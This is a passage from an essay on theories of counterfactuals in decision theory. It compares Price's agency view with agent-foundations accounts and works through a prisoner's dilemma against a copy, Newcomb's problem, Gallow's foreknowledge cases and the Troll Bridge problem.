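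Another commenter suggested that the paradoxes come from self-reference, and that people blame counterfactuals because their favourite examples are about their own behaviour. tailcalled liked this diagnosis. It fits the five-and-ten problem, where A goes wrong through a proof about its own search. But the reviewer also had trouble when she asked what B, someone else's program, would have earned by returning "digit".

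### Whether there is a right theory to find

Demski and Garrabrant warn that calling counterfactuals subjective doesn't explain what good deciders do. The warning applies to all these accounts, but it is weakest against Demski's later theory, which tries to say when a counterfactual belief is irrational. It is stronger against Leong's account, as he partly admits.

Soto has a more radical doubt, that there may be no right theory of counterfactuals to find. Soto compares the search for one to asking how many grains make a heap. "Heap" is a vague word, so nobody should expect a formula for it. Our sense that "if X had happened, Y would have" is correct may likewise come from a mix of experience and inborn habits that follows no compact rule. Every definition would then fail on some examples. Soto adds that telling an AI to produce a cancer cure and do nothing else may have the same problem,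 because "nothing else" would have to exclude the side effects that don't count as part of producing a cure.

Soto may well be right about the hard cases. When someone replaces the steps of A's code with their results one at a time, there may be no exact point at which A stops controlling the altered program. But vague words also have clear cases. Ten thousand grains of sand piled on a table are clearly a heap, and it is just as clear that U would pay $5 if A returned 5. A theory that can't account for this payment fails on an easy case.

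A reply to Soto claims that only people in the agent-foundations community find counterfactuals puzzling, and that the puzzle goes away once we assume that agents have incomplete knowledge of the world and themselves. The claim about the community is wrong, since Lewis, Williamson and their critics have argued about impossible antecedents for decades. The claim about incomplete knowledge is partly right, but B was uncertain about its own output and could still mistake a sign of a high digit for a way of getting one. Similar advice for agents that know everything is to *pretend* to know less by using a simplified model, but they would still have to decide what to leave out. The reviewer needed to forget B's output and keep the digit, and a simplified model could just as easily keep the output and leave out the digit.

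### Similarity and borrowing

These accounts resemble Price's and Ismael's closely enough to suggest borrowing, but there is little documentary evidence of it. The clearest citation comes from Soares and Fallenstein, who cite two of Price's papers, including the 1991 paper in which he used the agent's standpoint to separate real causes from spurious ones. They list that paper among attempts to repair evidential decision theory by letting an agent reconsider partway through deliberating, once it has learned what it would otherwise have done. They report that these attempts have been "largely unsuccessful to date". So an early statement of the agency view did reach agent foundations, but as an attempt to repair a rival decision theory rather than as an account of what causes or counterfactuals are.

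Taylor seems to have arrived at her view independently. She says she chose "agential" over "subjective" because a subject observes but doesn't necessarily act. She had seen the word in philosophy only in "agential realism", a view she says she doesn't understand well enough to discuss. In the same essay she compares herself with Drescher, Daniel Dennett and Yudkowsky, and likens her definition of causes to Pearl's. The essay would have been a natural place to mention an agency theory of causation if she had known of one.

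Leong's essay on the nature of counterfactuals refers to Lewis, Kant and Yudkowsky. In *Getting Unstuck on Counterfactuals*, he says he had concluded he should probably look into how philosophers handle circular reasoning, and that he might have made the same progress by reading "a philosophy paper or two". In his prize announcement, he invited reviews of the philosophical literature, where he supposed the topic might already have come up.

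*Physical grounds for causal perspectivalism* (2020) acknowledges borrowing from Price. It describes a physical machine with sensors, actuators and a part that learns to predict what the machine will sense after it acts, and it identifies causal relations with the internal settings of that learning part. The paper sets out Price's position alongside Woodward's, quotes Price repeatedly, and discusses Liu and Price's question about self-prediction during deliberation. A footnote thanks Price for pointing out a deficiency in the model and for drawing attention to Ramsey.

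Pearl's work is also a likely common source. *Lapsing Quickly into Fatalism* traces the interventionist approach to causes back to Ramsey and credits Woodward and Pearl with much of its recent influence. Ismael, Yudkowsky and Soares, Taylor, and tailcalled all build on Pearl's models. Anyone who learns from Pearl to think of a cause as something to adjust from outside, and then asks how a machine can adjust its own output, is likely to start thinking about the agent's standpoint.

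Forum essays rarely cite everything their writers have read, so missing citations don't rule out borrowing. But a shared teacher and a shared problem are enough to explain the resemblance. The convergence is some evidence that the approach is natural, though less than it would be if the two groups had nothing in common. It isn't evidence that either group has solved the problem, and they agree on very little about the direction of dependence, where A most needs help.

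| Account | Is the act open to the decider? | Role of limited computing power | Direction of dependence | Way of varying the act | Use in choosing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Critical agential account | Yes, by assumption | Stops the agent from predicting and defying its own computer | Assumed, from actions to later observations | Adopting another policy | Assumed; the decision theory is left for later |
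| Counterfactual nonrealism | Yes, until the agent knows what it will do | Source of the uncertainty | None beyond what follows from each action | None | Yes, the agent picks the best guaranteed result |
| Subjective theory | Not required, because counterfactuals are basic | No special role | Left to the agent's beliefs, within the rules | Trying an act when the information is worth the cost | Yes |
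| Circularity thesis | Only within augmented reality | No special role | Taken from the counterfactuals already in use | Imagining other agents and worlds | Yes, usefulness is the standard |
| Evolution as judge | Yes, inside the agent's boundary | Ignored in the proof sketch | Physical causation | Real variation in DNA or code | Yes, through selection by results |

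## Testing the extended account on decision problems

When the Berliner picked a doughnut in order to have grown up in Berlin, her choice stopped being evidence of where she grew up. Price tests for this by supposing that a random device assigns people to an act. If the people it picks still get the outcome more often, the act is worth performing for the sake of that outcome. Otherwise, the act is only a sign of it.

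He applies the test to a standard example, an imaginary gene that makes people more likely both to smoke and to get cancer, in a world where smoking itself does no harm. If a device picked people at random and made them quit, they would carry the gene as often as everyone else, so they would lose the pleasure of smoking without lowering their risk of cancer. Quitting seems to prevent cancer only because smokers are more likely to carry the gene.

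Price thinks a decider should judge her own acts as if a device like this had chosen them. While she is deliberating, she can't treat her act as correlated with anything she could find out before deciding, because once she found it out, she could break the correlation.

A and U pass the test easily. If A tossed a coin and returned whichever number came up, U would still pay that many dollars, because U runs A to get the number. So A should expect $5 from returning 5 and $10 from returning 10. The test is harder to apply when something other than a direct payment seems to depend on the agent's choice.

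### A prisoner's dilemma against a copy

Suppose a program plays the prisoner's dilemma against an exact copy of itself. The table gives the program's own winnings.

| | Copy cooperates | Copy defects |
|---|---|---|
| Program cooperates | $3 | $0 |
| Program defects | $4 | $1 |

If the copy makes the same move as the program with probability p, then cooperating earns 3p dollars on average, and defecting earns p + 4(1 − p), or 4 − 3p. So cooperating is better when p is greater than 2/3.

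Now suppose that the copy cooperates with some probability q, independent of the program's move. On average, cooperating earns 3q dollars and defecting earns 4q + (1 − q) = 3q + 1 dollars, so defecting is better by $1 whatever q is. The program's best move therefore depends on whether the two moves are still correlated when the program chooses freely.

It doesn't hold in a similar case with people. Suppose, using invented numbers, that half of all pairs of sisters grow up in trusting families and usually cooperate, that the other half usually defect, and that sisters make the same move 90% of the time. Sisters who cooperate then earn $2.70 on average, and those who defect earn $1.30. But if a coin chooses one sister's move while the other acts from habit, the other will cooperate half the time however the coin lands. The sister whose move the coin chooses then earns $1.50 on average by cooperating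 and $2.50 by defecting. The same is true if she sets her habits aside and chooses by weighing the payoffs, so she should defect.

The program can't separate itself from its copy in this way, because the copy responds to every reason as the program does. If the program notices that defecting is worth an extra dollar whatever the copy does, and defects for that reason, the copy notices this and defects too. Deliberation can break a correlation that comes from a shared upbringing, because it replaces the habits that the upbringing produced, but it can't break one that comes from the deliberation itself. So p stays at 1, and the program earns $3 by cooperating and $1 by defecting.

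Price borrows a condition from Michael Dummett that helps explain why this correlation is stable. Someone can coherently believe that her act affects something only if she can't find out its state before she acts. The program meets this condition because simulating the copy would take at least as long as making its own choice. If an outsider told the program what the copy would do, the program would have an input that the copy lacked, and the two would no longer be running the same computation. The first two conditions on the checklist, that the act is still open and that computing power is limited, therefore keep the correlation stable.

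The answer is the opposite when the programs choose at random. If the program tosses one coin and its copy tosses another, their moves match only half the time, so the program does better by defecting, just as the sister did. Price calls random choice a special case of deliberation, and infers that a correlation that survives deliberation will survive random choice too. Exact copies are a counterexample, because both programs decide to toss a coin but their coins can land differently.

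Tossing coins would be a poor choice for the programs anyway, since two copies that both do so will earn $2 each on average, while two that decide to cooperate will earn $3 each. An experimenter could also use a single coin to set the rule that both programs follow, in which case their moves would still be correlated. Price's explanation of the doughnut case therefore favours cooperating, while his random test favours defecting unless one coin sets both programs' moves.

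### The causal decision theorist's reply

Causal decision theorists, who rank acts by what they cause, would defect. The program's move has no physical effect on the copy's move, so cooperating gives up a dollar.

Gallow, in *Decision and foreknowledge* (2022), uses a different example to explain why people resist this kind of reasoning. Someone must take one of two boxes that contain the same amount of money. A perfect predictor put $100 in each box if it foresaw that she would take the left one, and $10 in each if it foresaw the right. Many people feel she should take the left box, which Gallow calls an illusion. Her choice determines what she should believe is in the boxes, and she mistakes this for control over what is in them.

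To dispel the illusion, Gallow suggests imagining that a friend is choosing and that we can see into the boxes. Whether we see $100 in both or $10 in both, we will think the friend has wasted $90 if they pay that much for the left one. We can judge the prisoner's dilemma in the same way. A bystander who sees that the copy has cooperated would not advise the program to cooperate, because it gets $4 by defecting and $3 by cooperating. A bystander who sees that the copy has defected would not advise it either, because the program then gets $1 by defecting and $0 by cooperating.

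This reply is good for the sisters but weaker for the programs, because a bystander who knows that the program and its copy are identical can tell what the program will do as soon as she sees the copy's move. The program could earn $4 only if the same code gave two different outputs from the same input, which would require a hardware fault in one machine. The $4 is like the $11 that A could never get from U2, the world that also paid for the output of an equivalent program.

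A causal decision theorist can still insist that only physical effects count. That position is consistent, but two copies that both accept it will earn $1 each.

The answer in this case depends on the direction of dependence and on how we vary the act. The agent-perspective account predicts that the sister should defect. It makes no prediction for the copies until we specify whether to vary one program's act or the rule both programs follow, and it can be fitted to either answer. Functional decision theory changes an output wherever the same decision function occurs, so it in effect varies the shared rule.

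Deciding what a program should do against a *near* copy is harder. The threshold of 2/3 is easy to calculate, but p has to be the chance that the near copy would follow the program's present reasoning to the same conclusion. A record of earlier games doesn't show that chance if both programs were playing from habit.

### Newcomb's problem

In Newcomb's problem, a predictor takes the place of the copy. The closed box holds $1,000,000 only if the predictor expected the agent to leave the $1,000 in the open box.

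If the predictor is right with probability r, the closed box alone is worth 1,000,000r dollars on average, and both boxes together are worth 1,000 + 1,000,000(1 − r). The two are equal when r is 50.05%, so taking one box has the higher average payoff even if the predictor is only slightly better than a coin toss. With the 99% accurate predictor that Price considers, the averages are $990,000 for one box and $11,000 for both. But the money is already in place, and taking both boxes gets the agent $1,000 more than taking one, whatever the closed box contains.

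On Price's test, the right choice depends on how the predictor works. If it is a seer who can foresee even the result of a coin toss, people who take only the closed box because a random device selected it will still find the million there, and the agent should take one box. A more realistic predictor would be bad at predicting random choices, so the correlation would disappear and the agent should take both boxes. Price warns that the test isn't foolproof, since the device might share a hidden cause with the prediction or might disturb the result. In Robert Nozick's original version of the problem, for example, the predictor penalises people who choose at random.

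A program is more likely to face a predictor that runs its code in advance. This predictor couldn't foresee a coin toss, so the random test would group it with the realistic predictors and favour taking both boxes. But it can foresee any choice the program reaches by reasoning, including a choice to take both boxes because the money is already there. Programs that reason this way earn $1,000, while programs that take one box earn $1,000,000. The predictor is in effect a copy of the program that moves first, and their choices are again correlated when the program deliberates but not when it tosses a coin.

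### Whether causes explain rational choice

Someone who takes only the closed box and finds the million faces the familiar objection that she would have had $1,000 more if she had taken both boxes. Price replies that this is false if the predictor was a seer. He proposes that an outcome depends causally on an act if and only if an ideally rational decider, considering whether to perform the act, would treat it as changing the outcome's probability. This is close to the definition of causes in terms of agent probabilities. By this standard, her choice caused the million to be in the box, and she would not have got it if she had taken both.

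Price uses a comparison with chance to defend this move, which can look like winning an argument by redefining a word. Suppose someone betting on a fair coin wins $100 if she correctly picks heads, or $50 if she correctly picks tails. A reliable crystal ball then shows that the coin lands tails on 99% of the occasions when she bets. Betting on heads is now worth $1 on average, and betting on tails $49.50. David Lewis held that evidence of this kind should override the known chances. Ned Hall prefers to say that the coin's chances were never 50%. They use the word "chance" differently, but both would have her bet on tails.

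Price thinks people should treat causes in the same way. They can say that causation works strangely when a seer fills the boxes, or that it works normally and causal decision theory has an exception here. Either way, the rational choice is to take one box. He sees a tension in Lewis, who would follow the crystal ball where it conflicts with chance but took both boxes in Newcomb's problem.

In *“Click!” Bait for Causalists*, Price and Liu (2018) favour the view that A counts as a cause of B because it is rational to do A in order to get B. They use an example of Dummett's to show why the opposite view, that it is rational to do A in order to get B because A causes B, leads to problems.

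Dummett imagined finding that envelopes never contained a bill when he said "Click!" before opening them, and that he could discover no ordinary explanation. He thought it would then be rational to say "Click!" in order not to have been sent a bill. In 1954 he called the connection "quasi-causation", because he thought real causes can't come after their effects. By 1964 he was willing to call such connections backwards causation. Price and Liu add a fee of two pence for each "Click!", which turns the example into a Newcomb problem. Either the envelope already contains a bill or it doesn't, so saying nothing saves two pence in both cases.

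A causal decision theorist who refuses to pay has to show that saying "Click!" isn't a cause. If she relies on a rule like "causes never come after their effects", she has to explain why rational people should follow it when those who pay two pence end up with fewer bills. If she says instead that causes are whatever it is rational to use as means, she can't appeal to causes to show that paying is irrational, because the two sides already disagree about whether paying is rational.

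Price and Liu conclude that taking one box is rational however people use the word "cause", provided both sides agree that one-boxers get rich. They accept that giving up smoking is pointless in the gene case, because a causal decision theorist can show, without assuming anything about causes that her opponent disputes, that those who give up do no better.

This argument is a serious challenge to causal decision theory, but it depends on long-run winnings being a neutral standard. Lewis didn't accept that standard because he thought the predictor had reserved the riches for irrational people, and he called the debate "hopelessly deadlocked".

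### Decisions with foreknowledge

Gallow argues that foreknowledge, meaning knowledge caused by the future events themselves, creates no new problems for causal decision theory. In one case, a bet on a fair coin costs $50 and pays $150 if the coin lands heads, and a reliable oracle reports that it will land tails. A causal theory that relied on the coin's 50% chance would value the bet at $25 and recommend it, which is terrible advice. Gallow replies that how the coin lands doesn't depend on whether anyone bets, so someone deciding whether to bet should hold the result fixed when she imagines betting. The bet then loses $50. This weakens the comparison with chance, because it shows how a causal decision theorist can trust an oracle about coins and still take both of Newcomb's boxes.

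Another case bears directly on the random test. On Christmas Eve, a girl and her sister each have a wrapped gift from Santa. One gift contains a toy and the other a lump of coal. The girl can put a decorative sticker on either gift, and the oracle reports that the gift with the sticker will turn out to contain the toy. Gallow notes that on Price's view, putting the sticker on her own gift would cause Santa to have given her the toy. Gallow thinks the sticker makes no difference to what Santa gave her.

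A coin toss wouldn't break this correlation. If a coin decided where the sticker went and the oracle was right, the girl would get the toy whenever the coin put the sticker on her gift. Gallow argues more generally that the dispute remains even if every choice is an intervention that nothing earlier has influenced. If so, the dispute is about what makes an act worth doing, and the fourth condition on the checklist can't settle it, because the two sides can agree that a correlation survives free choice and still disagree about whether to act on it.

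Gallow admits that causal decision theory's recommendations can depend on what the decider expects herself to do. For example, a pauper about to go into battle has a 10% chance of surviving without armour and a 90% chance with it, but the armour would cost his life savings. An oracle tells him that he will survive. If he cares ten times as much about his life as about his savings, the theory recommends buying the armour when he is more than 20% confident that he will buy it, and keeping his money otherwise. Gallow considers this a flaw, though one that also occurs in cases without foreknowledge. The first condition was meant to exclude this kind of dependence on self-prediction.

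One case in Gallow's last group resembles the five-and-ten problem. An agent can take $1 or $100, and the oracle reports that she will take the $1. Gallow says she should take the $100 anyway. As she reaches for it, she can become more confident that the oracle was wrong or that she misremembered the prophecy. This is good advice for a person, but A can't follow all of it. A had a proof that it would return 5, and it could suppose the proof was wrong only by supposing that its own axioms had failed.

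The answer to Newcomb's problem depends on the third and fourth conditions. The agent should take both boxes if dependence has to follow time, but one box if dependence follows the order of computation and the predictor has run the agent's code. The account predicts one box when the predictor is a seer and both boxes when the predictor relies on the agent's habits. When the predictor runs the agent's code, the account can be fitted to either choice.

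Price and Liu's answer to their own question is also hard for a program to use. If the program must identify the rational act before it can work out what causes what, it can't use causes to identify that act. It would have to rely on its conditional expectations instead, and those can be badly wrong.

### Troll Bridge

In the Troll Bridge problem, an agent decides whether to cross a bridge. It gains $10 if it crosses safely, gets nothing if it stays put, and loses $10 if the bridge blows up. A troll under the bridge will blow it up if the agent crosses and the axioms the agent reasons from are inconsistent. Nearly everyone believes the axioms of ordinary arithmetic are consistent, so an agent that reasons from them should be able to cross safely.

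Suppose the agent looks for a proof of each action's payoff and takes the action with the higher payoff. It also follows the chicken rule, so it takes any action that it proves it will not take. Let P be the sentence "if the agent crosses, it loses $10".

1. Suppose that the axioms prove P, and that the agent crosses anyway.
2. Staying provably pays nothing, which is better than losing $10. So the agent must have crossed either because of the chicken rule or because it also found a proof that crossing pays more.
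3. If it crossed because of the chicken rule, the axioms prove that it doesn't cross. If it found a second payoff for crossing, they prove this too, since crossing can't have two payoffs.
4. But the agent's code makes it cross whenever there is such a proof. The axioms can verify this, so they also prove that it *does* cross, and they are therefore inconsistent.
5. The troll blows up the bridge, and the agent loses $10. So if P has a proof, P is true.

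The agent's axioms can prove the conclusion of step 5, so by Löb's theorem they prove P. The agent finds the proof, stays where it is and gets nothing.

As in the five-and-ten problem, the proof contains no mistake, and P is true because the agent doesn't cross. This time, though, the chicken rule doesn't help. It keeps the agent from proving that it won't cross, but the agent can still prove that crossing would be a disaster, because it can't rule out that its axioms are inconsistent.

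Demski points out that staying would be reasonable if the agent had started with serious doubts about its axioms, but this agent refuses to cross however confident it was at the start. An agent could avoid this by being careless about logic, for instance by not fully believing what it has proved. Demski finds that fix unprincipled, since a more careful reasoner would then do worse.

By the random test, the agent should clearly cross. If a coin flip made the agent cross, crossing would be no evidence about the axioms, and the agent would collect its $10 as long as they were consistent. Crossing is related to inconsistent axioms as smoking is to the gene. A different troll could make the test fail by blowing up the bridge whenever an agent crossed at random, much as Nozick's predictor penalises random choices. Demski thinks that this problem would be unfair.

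### What it costs to cross

Demski's subjective theory, which treats an agent's counterfactual expectations as basic, blocks the argument at step 2. An agent that follows this theory could have a proof of P and still expect to gain $10 if it crossed. That expectation might lead it to cross, so its crossing would no longer show that the axioms were inconsistent. The rest of the argument would then fail, and Löb's theorem would no longer give a proof of P.

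Without a proof of P, the agent can also expect $10 *given* that it crosses. Its counterfactual and conditional expectations therefore agree in reality and differ only in the imagined case where P has a proof, so a bookmaker has nothing to exploit. This resembles Price's explanation of the doughnut case. An agent that crosses for the $10 has an ordinary reason to cross, and its crossing is not a sign that anything is wrong with its axioms.

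A troll could respond by blowing up the bridge whenever an agent crossed because the agent's counterfactual expectations differed from its conditional ones. Demski replies that no agent could succeed against this troll. Agents that follow their conditional expectations don't cross, and the troll would punish those that depart from them, so refusing to cross would not be foolish.

The solution has a drawback, because counterfactual expectations that can persist despite a proof can also persist despite evidence against them. Demski illustrates this with a repeated Newcomb problem in which the open box contains $1 and a perfect predictor puts $10 or nothing in the closed one. Suppose the agent starts out believing that its choice makes no difference to the closed box. It tries taking only that box, finds $10, and concludes that it would have got $11 by taking both. When it does take both, it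 gets $1, but this doesn't surprise it, because by then it expected the closed box to be empty.

Suppose also that a market sets the agent's expectations, as in logical induction, and that one trader bets that taking both boxes would pay only $1. The trader is right about every round in which the agent takes both. But in a round when the agent takes one box, the market settles on $11 as the value of taking both, and the trader probably loses the bet permanently. Demski suspects that traders with the correct view can never make a profit. If so, the agent may never learn that taking one box is better.

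The market could refund bets about any action the agent doesn't take. The trader would then lose nothing on those rounds, and the correct view could win. But in logical induction, the usual conditional bets respond to proofs, so a proof of P would make a bet on a safe crossing worthless, and the agent would again refuse to cross.

Demski would like to find refundable bets that don't respond to proofs in this way. He calls this a radical step. The conditional probability of a payoff given an action would no longer have to equal the probability of both divided by the probability of the action, even when the action has nonzero probability. He expects an agent using such bets would still need the chicken rule, and he hasn't worked out the details.

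Troll Bridge depends on the first and third conditions. The chicken rule keeps the act open, but it also gives the agent a way to cross for a bad reason, and the argument relies on this. To reach the right answer, the agent has to hold the consistency of its axioms fixed while it considers crossing. Under Price's test, it should cross. Demski's permissive rules allow it to cross but don't require it to, since an agent that initially expects the bridge to blow up could stay off it and never test that expectation.

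An agent that cooperates with its copy lets the copy's output vary with its choice, while an agent that crosses the bridge keeps the consistency of its axioms fixed. Both are logical facts, but the agent has good reason to treat them differently, because the copy repeats its deliberation and the axioms don't. An agent can learn this only by examining what the copy and the troll each depend on. It can't learn this from a coin toss, which would break the link with both the copy and the axioms.
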